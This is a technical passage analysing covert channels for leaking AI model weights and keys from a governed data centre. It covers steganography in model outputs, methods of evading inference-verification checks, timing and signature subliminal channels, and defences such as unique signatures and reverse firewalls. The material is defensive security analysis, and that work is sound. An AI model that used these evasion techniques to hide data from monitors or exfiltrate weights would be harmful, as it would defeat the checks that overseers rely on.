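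### The larger exit through model outputs

At a site that serves customers, the model's answers are probably a better way to steal weights than governance reports. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and uses a random number to pick one. An attacker who controls the server can instead pick tokens that encode a hidden message, while the answers still read normally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a check for model weights hidden in a model's answers. The host logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed, the number from which the server generates its random choices. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample with the same model and seeds, and flags tokens that an honest run would have been unlikely to produce.

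The two runs don't always match, even when nobody is cheating. Because computers round numbers, GPUs that add the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different result, which occasionally makes the model choose another token. In these experiments, only about 2% of tokens could vary this way. A careful attacker can hide data only in choices the check would accept.

The researchers tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. For a site that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, they estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the check. The estimate assumes that the logs and the checking server are trustworthy and that the attacker has no other channel, such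 as timing. The method gives no protection against leaks through governance reports, which would be another channel.

A later estimate is much less comforting. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, convert the 0.5% into about 0.1 hidden bits per token. They then consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

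200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would leak in less than three days, even with the check in place. In their scenario, the host is suspected of smuggling out the results of undeclared work, but the same arithmetic applies to an intruder.

Cankaya and colleagues describe this as a worst case, in which every GPU serves customers at full speed and the attacker controls every answer. Most of the difference from the 200-day estimate comes from the amount of traffic. Their cluster would produce about 35 trillion tokens a day, or about 140 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token, compared with the one terabyte that Rinberg and colleagues assumed.

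With half as many accelerators, the example site would leak 20 million bits per second through its answers in the same worst case. That is 12,000 times the 1,667 bits per second from hiding one bit in each heartbeat, but only about 20 times the upper limit for the detailed telemetry. If the site served customers on that scale, cutting the heartbeat channel to 10 bits per second would hardly change how quickly its weights could leak.

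A site used only for training has few customers to answer, so governance reports might be the largest regular flow of data it has to let out. A host can also delay, filter or regenerate its answers to customers, but it can't do that to a signed report without the verifier's agreement. The channel through answers may also shrink. Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has released software that makes a large model's output exactly reproducible. If the checking server can reproduce every token, an attacker has almost no room to hide data in the choice of tokens, and the reports become relatively more important.

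### Why a limit on each channel fails

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1980s criteria for secure computers, classed a covert channel's bandwidth as "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Where possible, administrators were supposed to be able to audit the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

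An accelerator that leaked one hidden bit per heartbeat would leak 0.017 bits per second, a sixth of the rate at which the Orange Book called for auditing. Together, though, the site's accelerators would leak more than 16 times the rate that the Orange Book called high. If each one leaked at the acceptable limit of 1 bit per second, the site's full model weights would leak in two and a half years, and a 16-fold compressed copy in 58 days.

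The Orange Book belongs to a series of government manuals called *The Rainbow Books*, which also includes a guide to analysing covert channels. The guide explains that the capacities of channels operating in parallel add up, and recommends accounting for this when assessing the threat to a particular system. The Orange Book itself neither required nor recommended doing so. That omission might not have mattered much for a single shared computer with a handful of channels, but it matters a great deal for 100,000 accelerators, each of which might have separate channels in its signatures, telemetry and timing.

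The guide also finds no specific policy behind the choice of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and uses two examples to show why the limit should depend on the secret. In the first, a computer processes 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the total. The guide treats that rate as tolerable because an audit would probably detect a longer leak.

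In the second example, the computer generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in less than 11 minutes, leaving most of the session exposed. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second instead. The tolerable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of 5 million, and neither is close to the Orange Book's general limit.

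### Secrets too small for a rate

Even a very low rate can mislead, because it is an average over a long time. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show this with a channel that slows down every time someone uses it. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third four and the fourth eight. After *n* bits, the total time is 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is:

*n* ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

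This approaches zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers the first four bits perfectly in 15 units of time. Moskowitz and Kang also describe another zero-capacity channel, which sends 100 bits at once and nothing but noise afterwards.

Governance reports can leak keys even when their average leak rate is very low. A 128-bit installation identifier could reveal half of a 256-bit key, though its leak rate averaged over the machine's life is practically zero. The 640 free bits in a daily GPU attestation average only 0.007 bits per second, but a single attestation could carry two whole keys.

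Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The defender specifies how long a message must be, how quickly it must arrive and how accurate it must be to do harm. A system meets the criterion if its covert channels can't deliver such a message.

A leaked key can be useful to a thief even if some of its bits are wrong or missing. If a noisy channel delivers a 256-bit key with five bits wrong, there are about 8.8 billion ways to choose which five to correct, few enough for a computer to try them all. A thief who knows 200 bits of the key has only 56 left to guess, which is within reach of powerful computers, though guessing would be hopeless if 128 bits were still unknown.

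### A budget for the example site

The host can rearrange the time-to-leak formula to find the highest rate that would keep each secret safe for as long as necessary. The budget below assumes that the weights will be valuable for two years, that a thief might compress them 160-fold, and that at least 128 bits of any key must stay unknown.

| Secret | Most the reports may hide | Equivalent in heartbeats |
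|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits in two years, or 790 bits per second across the site | Just under one bit in every two |
| A key held by one accelerator and replaced daily | 128 bits per day from that accelerator | One bit in every 11 |
| A key shared by all accelerators for two years | 128 bits in two years across the site | One bit in every 820 million |
| A one-bit fact | Nothing | No hidden bits at all |

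Each limit covers all the data hidden in the reports, including in telemetry, attestations and timing. If heartbeats used the whole allowance, any other leak would exceed the limit. A sensible host would set its targets well below these limits, especially for weights that could also leak through the model's answers.

The second row applies only if an old key becomes worthless once the host replaces it, as with a key that merely proves a device's identity during a session. If a thief has already copied a file encrypted with the old key, replacing the key does not help, and the old key must stay secret for as long as the file is valuable.

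No practical limit on the reports' rate will satisfy the third row. The host would do better to give each accelerator its own key, or to keep the shared key in a component that cannot influence the reports and whose memory the reporting firmware cannot read. The channel might still exist, but the sender would have no shared key to leak.

The facts in the fourth row are even harder to protect. One heartbeat can reveal whether a secret training run has started, or whether a new model has passed a certain test, if the sender and receiver have agreed on a code beforehand. Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to stop every bit from escaping is probably futile. The host has to restrict which components and programs can learn such facts, or accept that they may get out.

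## Measuring the capacity of a hidden channel

The host has to calculate a channel's capacity to check it against the budget. For the example site, the limits were 790 bits per second across all reports to protect the weights, and 128 bits per day from any one accelerator to protect a key replaced daily. The calculation starts with how many different signals the sender can produce and how quickly it can send them. Noise reduces the capacity, though often by less than the host might hope.

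### Counting distinguishable values

Besides timing channels, Moskowitz and Kang describe storage channels, in which the receiver sees different responses that all take the same time. A power reading that a device reports every minute can serve as one. Its upper limit is the earlier limit for a single field multiplied by the reporting rate:

capacity ≤ log₂(number of distinguishable values) × reports per second

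A value adds to a channel's capacity only if the sender can produce it and the receiver can tell it apart from the others. If firmware can falsify the power reading, the host's own meter limits the reading to the 21 values in the earlier telemetry table, or 4.4 bits. One reading per accelerator per minute gives about 7,300 bits per second across the example site, nine times the limit for the weights.

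A program that changes the real power draw can use values beyond those 21, because its readings are accurate and will match the host's meter. If the program could hold the chip at eight power levels that the receiver can tell apart, it could send 3 bits per reading, or 5,000 bits per second across the site.

### What noise takes away

Suppose instead that the program uses only two levels, busy for a 1 and idle for a 0. Other work on the chip disturbs the readings, so the receiver gets each bit wrong with probability *q*, whichever bit the program sent. Information theorists call this a binary symmetric channel.

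Mutual information measures how much a reading tells the receiver. It is the receiver's uncertainty before seeing the reading minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the program sends 0s and 1s equally often, the receiver starts with one full bit of uncertainty. What remains after the reading is:

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.1, *H*(*q*) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits, so each reading delivers 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Capacity is the most mutual information that the sender can achieve by varying how often it uses each signal. For this channel, the sender achieves the most by using both signals equally often, so the capacity is 1 − *H*(*q*) bits per reading.

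| Chance of a wrong bit | Capacity per reading | Whole site | Time to leak a 256-bit key from one accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1,667 bits/s | 4.3 hours |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 1,530 bits/s | 4.6 hours |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 885 bits/s | 8 hours |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 315 bits/s | 23 hours |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 48 bits/s | 6 days |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits/s | Never |

The last column assumes ideal coding, and a real code for such a short message would take somewhat longer. The channel meets the 790-bit limit only if at least about 12% of the bits are wrong.

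Some noise affects only one of the two signals. For example, a malicious program might be able to raise an error flag at will but not stop genuine faults from raising it too. If a raised flag means 1, every 1 arrives correctly, but a fault can turn a 0 into a 1. If this happens to 10% of the 0s, the capacity is 0.76 bits per report, compared with 0.53 if 10% of the 1s are also flipped.

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, shows that a channel's capacity can depend heavily on what the receiver knows about the noise. In his example, several users can flip a switch, and one tries to send a bit to another by flipping it or leaving it alone. The capacity is zero if the other users' flips are completely unpredictable, but a full bit each time if the receiver knows or controls those flips, because it can then allow for them. Similarly, an accomplice who knew the schedule of ordinary jobs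 at a data centre could subtract their effect from the power readings.

Millen also warns against confusing bits per observation with bits per second. Reading a value more often does not help the receiver much if the sender hasn't had time to change it. A chip takes a while to warm up and cool down, so 60 temperature readings a minute would not necessarily carry 60 times as much information as one.

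### Hiding data in the gaps between messages

Timing channels need a different calculation, because some signals take longer to send than others. Suppose a device can leave a gap of one or two seconds between messages, and nothing disturbs the timing. In three seconds, it can produce three patterns: 1+1+1, 1+2 and 2+1. It can produce five patterns in four seconds and eight in five seconds.

Every pattern starts with either a one-second or a two-second gap. The number of patterns that fill *t* seconds is therefore the number that fill *t* − 1 seconds plus the number that fill *t* − 2 seconds. Over a long time, the count grows by the same factor *x* every second, where:

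*x*⁻¹ + *x*⁻² = 1

The solution is *x* ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. Since the number of possible messages multiplies by 1.618 every second, the capacity is log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per second. The same reasoning works for any set of gaps *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. The capacity *C* is the number for which:

2^(−*C*·*t*₁) + 2^(−*C*·*t*₂) + … = 1

Dividing one bit by the average gap underestimates the capacity when the two gaps differ, because it assumes that the sender uses both equally often. A sender can transmit more bits per second by using the short gap more. The error is small for gaps of one and two seconds, where the average is 1.5 seconds and the estimate is 0.67 bits per second. For gaps of one and ten seconds, the estimate is 0.18 bits per second, but the true capacity is 0.26.

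*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) compares a similar shortcut with an exact method that Millen developed later. On one operating system, their results differed by at most 20% when a 0 and a 1 took similar times to send. The shortcut can be much less accurate after a defender adds a delay to only one of the signals, which is when the host most needs a reliable figure. The exact method can also handle channels where the time a signal takes depends on the previous signal. For these, the analyst writes a separate counting equation for each state of the channel and solves the equations together.

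A sender with more than two gaps to choose from can send information much faster. If the device could use any gap of at least one second, in steps of a tenth of a second, the capacity would rise from 0.69 to about 2.6 bits per second. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) warns that extra signals can greatly increase a timing channel's capacity. An analyst who assumes the sender will use only "early" and "late" may therefore badly underestimate the capacity.

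The example site's heartbeats are easier to analyse because each has its own one-minute slot. Choosing a later time within the slot does not delay the next heartbeat, so the storage formula applies. Suppose that each heartbeat can leave at any point within one second and that the receiver can distinguish times 10 milliseconds apart. That gives 100 distinguishable send times:

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per heartbeat

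6.6 bits × 100,000 accelerators ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 11,000 bits per second

At that rate, the uncompressed weights would take about 23 years to leak. With 16-fold compression, this falls to about 17 months, and with the 160-fold compression that the budget allows for, to about 52 days. A single accelerator could leak a 256-bit key in 39 minutes.

Making the timing coarser reduces the capacity slowly, because halving the number of distinguishable send times removes only one bit from each heartbeat. Even two distinguishable times would allow 1,667 bits per second, more than twice the limit for the weights. To meet that limit without noise, the host would have to fix the send time so closely that the receiver could learn nothing from it.

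### Random delays and queues

Networks and busy computers delay messages at random, which makes the sender's timing harder to read. *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) calculates the effect on capacity for a system that normally answers a query after one tick (an arbitrary unit of time), or after two if the sender interferes. Other users add a random extra delay. The receiver waits at most two ticks before recording a 1 and sending the next query.

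The capacity is the mutual information per signal divided by the average time a signal takes, using the mix of signals that makes this ratio largest. Without extra delay, it is 0.69 bits per tick, as before. If the extra delay averages half a tick, it falls to about 0.41 bits per tick. The sender therefore keeps about 60% of the original capacity, even though delays that long relative to the signals would look severe on a graph.

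Messages may also have to wait in a queue, for example at a gateway that checks reports one at a time before they leave the site. A queue disturbs the timing more thoroughly than a simple random delay, because one slow message holds up the messages behind it. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculate how much information the arrival times can still carry through a queue with one server. For a given average service time, the capacity is lowest when service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. Even then, the queue can carry 1/e nats, or about 0.53 bits, per average service time. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

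Suppose one gateway forwards all the example site's heartbeats, taking an average of 0.25 milliseconds for each. An intruder who controlled when the heartbeats arrived could send about 2,100 bits per second through the gateway, even if its service times varied in the way that most disrupts the signal. That is still more than twice the limit for the weights.

With exponential service times, feedback telling the sender when each message left the queue does not increase this capacity, so preventing the accomplice from replying would not lower it. Feedback can make a difference with some other service patterns, which *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* (2017) examines.

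An intruder who cannot create heartbeats may still be able to delay those that pass through a server. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival*, by Ferrante, Quek and Win, analyses channels where messages arrive at random and the sender encodes data in the extra delay it gives each one. The paper mentions covert communication as a possible use.

A gateway could also add its own delays to jam the channel. Sundaresan and Verdú show in *Robust decoding for timing channels* that suitable codes still get data through. If the gateway adds as much delay on average as its normal service time, the sender's guaranteed rate falls by half.

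### Short secrets and the chance of a correct guess

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if the whole secret sometimes leaks. Smith illustrates this problem with two programs in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. For a 256-bit key, the first program prints the entire key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints only the last 33 bits of the key.

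The first program reveals the entire key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 223 bits unknown, far too many to guess. Yet the second leaks slightly more when measured by mutual information, at 33 bits compared with an average of 32.2 for the first.

Smith therefore proposes measuring min-entropy leakage, which depends on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly at the first attempt:

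leakage = log₂(chance after seeing the output ÷ chance before)

Each bit of leakage doubles the attacker's chance. By this measure, the first program leaks about 253 bits and the second still leaks 33.

The difference between min-entropy leakage and mutual information also matters for noisy channels. If the receiver gets one bit of a key through a channel with a 10% error rate, the chance of guessing that bit correctly rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, so the min-entropy leakage is 0.85 bits. The mutual information is only 0.53 bits, so a host that used it would underestimate the risk to the key.

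Counting distinguishable values avoids this problem. If a set of reports can take *N* different forms, its min-entropy leakage cannot exceed log₂ *N*, with or without noise. The host can therefore use the same count for keys as for weights, as long as it totals the leakage over the key's lifetime instead of relying on a rate. One accelerator with 100 possible send times per heartbeat could leak about 9,600 bits a day, 75 times the limit of 128. Only 19 heartbeats a day could vary this way without exceeding the limit, assuming nothing else leaked.

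A channel leaks nothing by this measure, whatever the attacker already believes about the secret, only if the probability of each output is the same for every possible secret. The lecture slides *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014) state this condition in terms of "min-capacity", the highest min-entropy leakage over all the attacker's possible starting beliefs.

Smith concedes that a single number can't describe every threat. A program that always reveals all but three bits of the key has almost the same min-entropy leakage as one that reveals the whole key one time in eight. If the attacker can try several keys, the first program is worse. If one wrong guess would raise an alarm, the second might be worse, because the attacker knows when it has revealed the key and can wait until then to guess.

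### Adding up channels and accelerators

If a report has a power field with 21 possible values and 100 possible send times, the sender can choose among 21 × 100 = 2,100 combinations. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the report can hide 4.4 + 6.6 = 11 bits. Across the example site, the total is about 18,400 bits per second, or 23 times the limit for the weights.

An earlier conference paper by Anantharam and Verdu (1994), also called *Bits through queues*, shows that a link that forwards only one bit at a time can carry more bits of information per second than the number of bits it forwards, because their timing carries information too.

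Adding the limits from such counts never underestimates the combined limit, even if the channels affect one another, because those effects can only rule out some of the combinations. When adding capacities, Gligor advises assuming that the senders need no time to coordinate.

The sum may be far too high. Smith compares two kinds of yes-or-no question about a secret number, "Is it exactly this?" and "Is it at least this?", each of which can leak up to one bit. Twenty well-chosen questions of the second kind can distinguish about a million possibilities, which is the full 20 bits. Twenty of the first kind have only 21 possible outcomes, because the questioning ends once the answer is yes, so they leak at most 4.4 bits. A host can use the lower figure if it can show that the reports allow only the first kind of question. Otherwise it should use the sum.

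Adding capacities that already include a reduction for noise is riskier, because the sum can understate the total. Adding them is safe if the noise in each channel is independent of the noise in the others, but accelerators in the same building share power supplies, cooling and networks, so their noise may be correlated. Suppose that half the time, a random disturbance flips the readings of two neighbouring accelerators together. Each reading on its own is useless to the receiver, so each channel has zero capacity. But if one accelerator always sends 0, the receiver can tell from its reading whether the disturbance occurred, and correct the other reading. Together, the two channels carry one bit per pair of readings.

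### How estimates come out too low

Measurements taken on a busy machine can underestimate a channel's capacity, because the noise may disappear when the machine is quiet and the sender can wait for that. Gligor cites an analysis in which other programs cut a channel's capacity by up to about 75%, but says that an estimate of the maximum should leave them out. On an AI cluster, a malicious job may have an accelerator to itself, with no other work to disturb its signals. The host should count only noise that it adds itself and that the sender can neither predict nor switch off.

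A channel can leak secrets even if messages arrive garbled, because the sender can use an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the receiver can correct the errors. The simplest code sends each bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority. With 10% errors, this reduces the error rate to 2.8% but also cuts the speed to a third. Better codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any speed below the channel's capacity, which is 0.53 bits per reading in this case. An experiment that fails to send a message without a code therefore does not show that the channel is safe.

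Testing a single device can miss the problem. At a 40% error rate, one accelerator's readings look almost random, and its capacity is only 0.03 bits per minute. But if 1,001 accelerators all send the same bit and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than once in a billion times. Better codes would send far more data with the same accelerators, and the whole site could leak up to 48 bits per second. At that rate, a key shared by all the accelerators would leak in about five seconds.

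Gligor advises analysts to measure the fastest way of operating the channel, repeat the measurements many times, and record the exact configuration, since even the amount of memory in a computer can change the result. The host of a mixed fleet of accelerators would have to repeat the measurement for each chip model and firmware version, and again after an update.

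## Removing hidden messages from signatures and random values

An "all OK" heartbeat contains little apart from its signature, so a dishonest chip on the example site would have the most room to hide data there. Many signature schemes allow about 2²⁵⁶ valid signatures per message, so the chip could hide about 256 bits in each heartbeat by choosing which one to send. Simmons discovered this subliminal channel at Sandia National Laboratories while studying a plan to count missiles.

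### Counting missiles without giving away their positions

In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Under the plan described in Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, trucks would have moved 100 missiles around the field at random. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have detected whether a missile was there, signed the one-bit answer and sent it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that the messages needed signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge.

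Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each sensor could leak ten extra bits, the Soviets could aim at the 100 full silos instead of all 1,000. The Americans were in much the same position as the host of a governed data centre, because they had to forward signed messages from a device they didn't control.

Some details of this story are doubtful. The missile that the Carter administration planned to hide among many shelters was the MX, which the Air Force was developing to succeed the Minuteman III (Sevin 2019, *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*). SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement often linked to the plan, does not seem to have limited the Americans to 100 Minuteman missiles. It is also unclear exactly how the Soviet device would have hidden the bits. The plan never went into use, but the weakness Simmons found was real whichever missile it concerned.

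### Why reading every message is not enough

Engineers working on treaty monitoring had already tried to rule out hidden messages with "authentication without secrecy". The monitored country must be able to read every message the sensor sends but unable to forge one (Simmons, 1985, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*).

In his example, the sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host uses a different key, which can only decrypt, to check that each message contains the expected reading and nothing else before forwarding it. If the host tried to forge a message by picking 64 bits at random, the decrypted result would contain the 16 zeros only once in 65,536 attempts on average.

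This works less well if the same key both encrypts and decrypts. The host can't have the key in advance, because it could then forge readings. It therefore has to forward each message unread and can check it only after any hidden data has left.

But Simmons realised that the sensor could hide information even if the host read every message. Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same reading. It can use the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The host decrypts the message and sees only the reading it expected. The receiver also decrypts the message, then encrypts the reading with each key to see which one produced the original message, and so whether the bit is 0 or 1.

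The hidden bit makes forgery slightly easier because it doubles the number of acceptable messages. A random guess now succeeds once in 32,768 attempts. To rule out hidden data, the host would have to know that each reading has only one acceptable encrypted form.

### How a random number carries data

Simmons found a much larger channel in a signature scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. The widely used DSA and ECDSA schemes are variants of it. To sign a message *m*, the device picks a fresh random number *r*, calculates *x* from it, and then finds the *y* that satisfies:

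*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

Here *u* is the device's private key, *p* is a large public prime number, and "mod *p* − 1" means that only the remainder after dividing by *p* − 1 matters. The signature consists of *x* and *y*.

As a small example, let *p* = 23, the public base be 5, *u* = 6 and *m* = 9. If the device picks *r* = 7, then *x* = 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. The matching *y* is 15, because 6 × 17 + 7 × 15 = 207, which leaves a remainder of 9, which is *m*, when divided by 22.

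Anyone can check this signature with the public key. Without the private key, an observer has one equation with two unknowns, *u* and *r*, and can't work out *r* from *x* when the numbers are of realistic size. But a receiver who knows that *u* = 6 can solve the equation and get *r* = 7. Malicious firmware can therefore send data by using it as *r*. If the firmware encrypts the data first, *r* looks just like a random number.

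This is the broad channel, which uses nearly all of the random number. With 256 bits per signature, the example site could leak about 427,000 bits per second, 540 times the budget's limit for the weights. Leaking the full weights would take 217 days, or 14 days with 16-fold compression, or less than a day and a half with the 160-fold compression the budget allows for.

The receiver needs the private key, which is easy to get if the chip is dishonest. The designer might have recorded the key at the factory. If not, the firmware can choose *r* for its first signature by a rule that the receiver knows, so the receiver can work out *r* and solve the same equation for the private key, *u*. One heartbeat is enough to reveal the key, and each later one can carry 256 hidden bits.

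### Hiding a few bits by trying again

A sender may not want the receiver to have the private key, since the receiver could then forge reports. The sender can still use a narrow channel, which carries only a few bits per signature. For example, the sender and receiver might agree that bits 72–81 of the signature's first half will carry the message. The sender then tries different random numbers until those ten bits match the message. Anderson's chapter describes this method for DSA.

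Each extra hidden bit doubles the average number of attempts needed, so 10 bits take about 1,000 attempts, 20 about a million and 40 about a trillion. Simmons (1998), in *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels*, discusses his conjecture that a sender who does not fully trust the receiver always faces a logarithmic limit of this kind.

The narrow channel is still too fast for the example site. A chip that sends one heartbeat a minute needs 17 attempts per second to hide ten bits in each heartbeat's signature. It can make these attempts before it has the message, because the first half of a DSA signature does not depend on the message. The site would leak about 16,700 bits per second, 21 times the limit for the weights. One accelerator could leak a 256-bit key in 26 minutes.

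### Why the host cannot detect dishonest signing code

Later research studied attacks that replace honest cryptographic code with a version that leaks. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) calls these algorithm-substitution attacks and studies them in encryption. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) extends the work to signatures.

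In one attack, the dishonest code shares a secret key with the receiver. For each signature, the code tries random numbers until a bit computed from the signature using this key matches the next bit of the secret being leaked. This takes about two attempts per signature. The receiver computes the same bits to recover the secret. Ateniese and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the device's private signing key cannot feasibly tell these signatures from honest ones, provided the signature scheme uses at least about seven random bits.

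They also found an attack on schemes with very little randomness. The Katz–Wang scheme uses one random bit per signature, and anyone can work out which bit the signer used. The dishonest code sets this bit by combining a secret bit with one from a random string it shares only with the receiver. The result is perfectly random to everyone else, so no statistical test can detect the leak. Reducing the randomness to a single bit would not be enough, because even one hidden bit per heartbeat exceeds the example site's limit for the weights.

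The host might find the malicious code by taking the chip apart, but that might not reveal what had already leaked. Attackers can put only a public key in the code and keep the matching private key. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, note that someone who reverse-engineers such code learns only the public key. The host would then know that the chip had been sending hidden messages but could not read them.

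### Signatures with only one valid value

The most direct remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. Ateniese and colleagues prove that replacing the signing code then gains the attacker nothing, as long as the signatures it produces always pass the normal check. Since each message has only one valid signature, the original code and the replacement must produce the same one.

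RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, allows only one valid signature per message if the key is generated honestly and the padding is fixed, meaning that a set rule turns the message into a number. The device raises that number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large public number. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to a public power, taking the remainder again, and seeing whether the original number comes back. The host must choose the padding carefully, because a common alternative, PSS, normally adds random data to each signature.

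BLS, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, is another unique scheme. The device converts the message into a point on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together under special rules, and multiplies that point by its private key. A BLS signature can be as short as 48 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA with a 3,072-bit key. The host should also reject alternative encodings of the same signature, since a device that could choose between two encodings could hide one bit in the choice.

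The proof assumes that the code produces a valid signature for every possible message, but an attacker may have planted an exception. Ateniese and colleagues discuss code that signs normally until it receives a secret trigger message, then outputs its private key instead of a signature. Testing would almost certainly miss this, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. In a governance scheme, the verifier often sends the chip a random-looking challenge to sign, so a dishonest verifier could send the trigger at any time.

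The host can block the obvious version of this attack by checking every signature before it leaves the site, because a private key sent in place of a signature would fail the check. The host can also help choose the challenge, so that the verifier can't decide when to send the trigger. For unique signatures, Ateniese and colleagues prove that rare exceptions of this kind do not help an attacker who sees only signatures on random messages.

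In the second of his 1998 papers, Simmons asks whether anyone can reduce a subliminal channel's capacity to exactly zero. With unique signatures, a valid signature can hide nothing, but a chip can still fail to sign. The failure itself may be a signal, so the host has to limit failures separately.

### Why deterministic signing does not solve the problem

Deterministic ECDSA and EdDSA look like an easier solution because they need no random number generator. They calculate *r* from the message and secret data only the device has, so an honest implementation produces the same signature each time the device signs the same message.

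But the check that outsiders perform does not test how the device calculated *r*, so it would also accept any of the roughly 2²⁵⁶ other valid signatures. Only someone with the device's secret data can confirm that the device followed the rule, and the host can't be given that data because it could then forge reports.

Asking the chip to sign a message twice and comparing the signatures doesn't help much either. Malicious code can store its previous answer, or calculate its hidden data by a fixed rule so that the same message always gets the same signature. Real heartbeats also contain a changing time or counter, so the chip would not normally sign the same one twice. Ateniese and colleagues confirm that their attacks also work on some deterministic schemes.

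A chip could use a new key each day and reveal the old one once the verifier had received all of that day's reports. The host could then recalculate every signature and find any that broke the rule. However, the host would learn about a leak only after it had happened, as with the early treaty sensors that used a single key. The prospect of later detection might deter a chip designer who badly wants to avoid being caught, but it would not protect a key that a thief could use immediately.

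### Random numbers that neither side controls

Some fields, such as the GPU's nonce in an attestation, need random values. The host and the chip can choose these values together, using a coin-flipping protocol that neither can rig.

Suppose the chip and the host need four random bits. The chip picks 1011 and sends the host a commitment, which is a hash of its choice together with a long random string. The hash hides the choice and prevents the chip from changing it later. The host then picks 0110 and sends it openly. The chip reveals its choice and the random string, and the host checks them against the hash. Both then combine the two choices with XOR, which gives 1 wherever the bits differ and 0 wherever they match, so the result is 1101.

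If either party chose at random, the result is random, whatever the other party did. Without the commitment, a chip that saw the host's 0110 first could pick its own bits to produce any result. Cankaya and colleagues propose a similar method for rewriting random fields in network traffic, in which both parties commit before either reveals its value.

The random number in an ECDSA signature has to stay secret, because anyone who knows it can calculate the private key. The chip and the host therefore need a version in which the host can check the result without learning it. ECDSA uses a fixed public point *G* on an elliptic curve. Multiplying *G* by a secret number is easy, but working back from the answer to the number is not feasible. The protocol has five steps:

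1. The chip picks a secret random number *a*, calculates the point *aG*, and sends the host a hash of that point.
2. The host picks a random number *b* and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip reveals *aG*, and the host checks it against the hash.
4. The chip signs the report, using *a* + *b* as its random number.
5. The host calculates *aG* + *bG* and checks that the first half of the signature matches this point.

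The host never learns *a*, so it can't calculate the private key. The chip also can't steer the sum, because it committed to *a* before it saw *b*. That leaves only two possible values for the signature's second half, and anyone can convert one into the other, so the host chooses between them itself.

*True2F* (2018) uses a protocol of this kind for U2F tokens, small devices that people use to log in to websites. The browser takes the host's role and prevents a dishonest token from leaking secrets through its signatures. The signatures are still ordinary ECDSA signatures, so websites don't have to change anything. A verifier of AI chips wouldn't have to either, although the chips' firmware would have to support the protocol. On the token the researchers tested, a login took 57 milliseconds instead of 23. An extra 34 milliseconds would hardly matter for a chip that signs once a minute.

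A dishonest chip might still abandon the protocol when the result doesn't encode the bits it is trying to leak, falsely report a fault, and start again. If the host allowed 1,000 restarts per heartbeat, the chip could hide about ten bits in each heartbeat, as in the narrow channel. The host should therefore require the chip to finish with the numbers it has already committed to, and treat repeated failures as a fault.

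### A firewall that rewrites signatures

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz propose a more general defence, the cryptographic reverse firewall, which sits between a possibly dishonest computer and the outside world and changes the messages passing through. The firewall must not break the protocol when the computer is honest. If the computer is dishonest, the firewall must preserve the security that an honest computer would have provided and stop the computer from leaking information.

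The firewall has no access to the computer's secrets and needs only public information. A host could place several firewalls in a row, perhaps from different suppliers, and would be safe as long as at least one worked correctly. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz compare the firewall to the warden in Simmons's story, who must pass on two prisoners' messages but wants to remove any escape plans.

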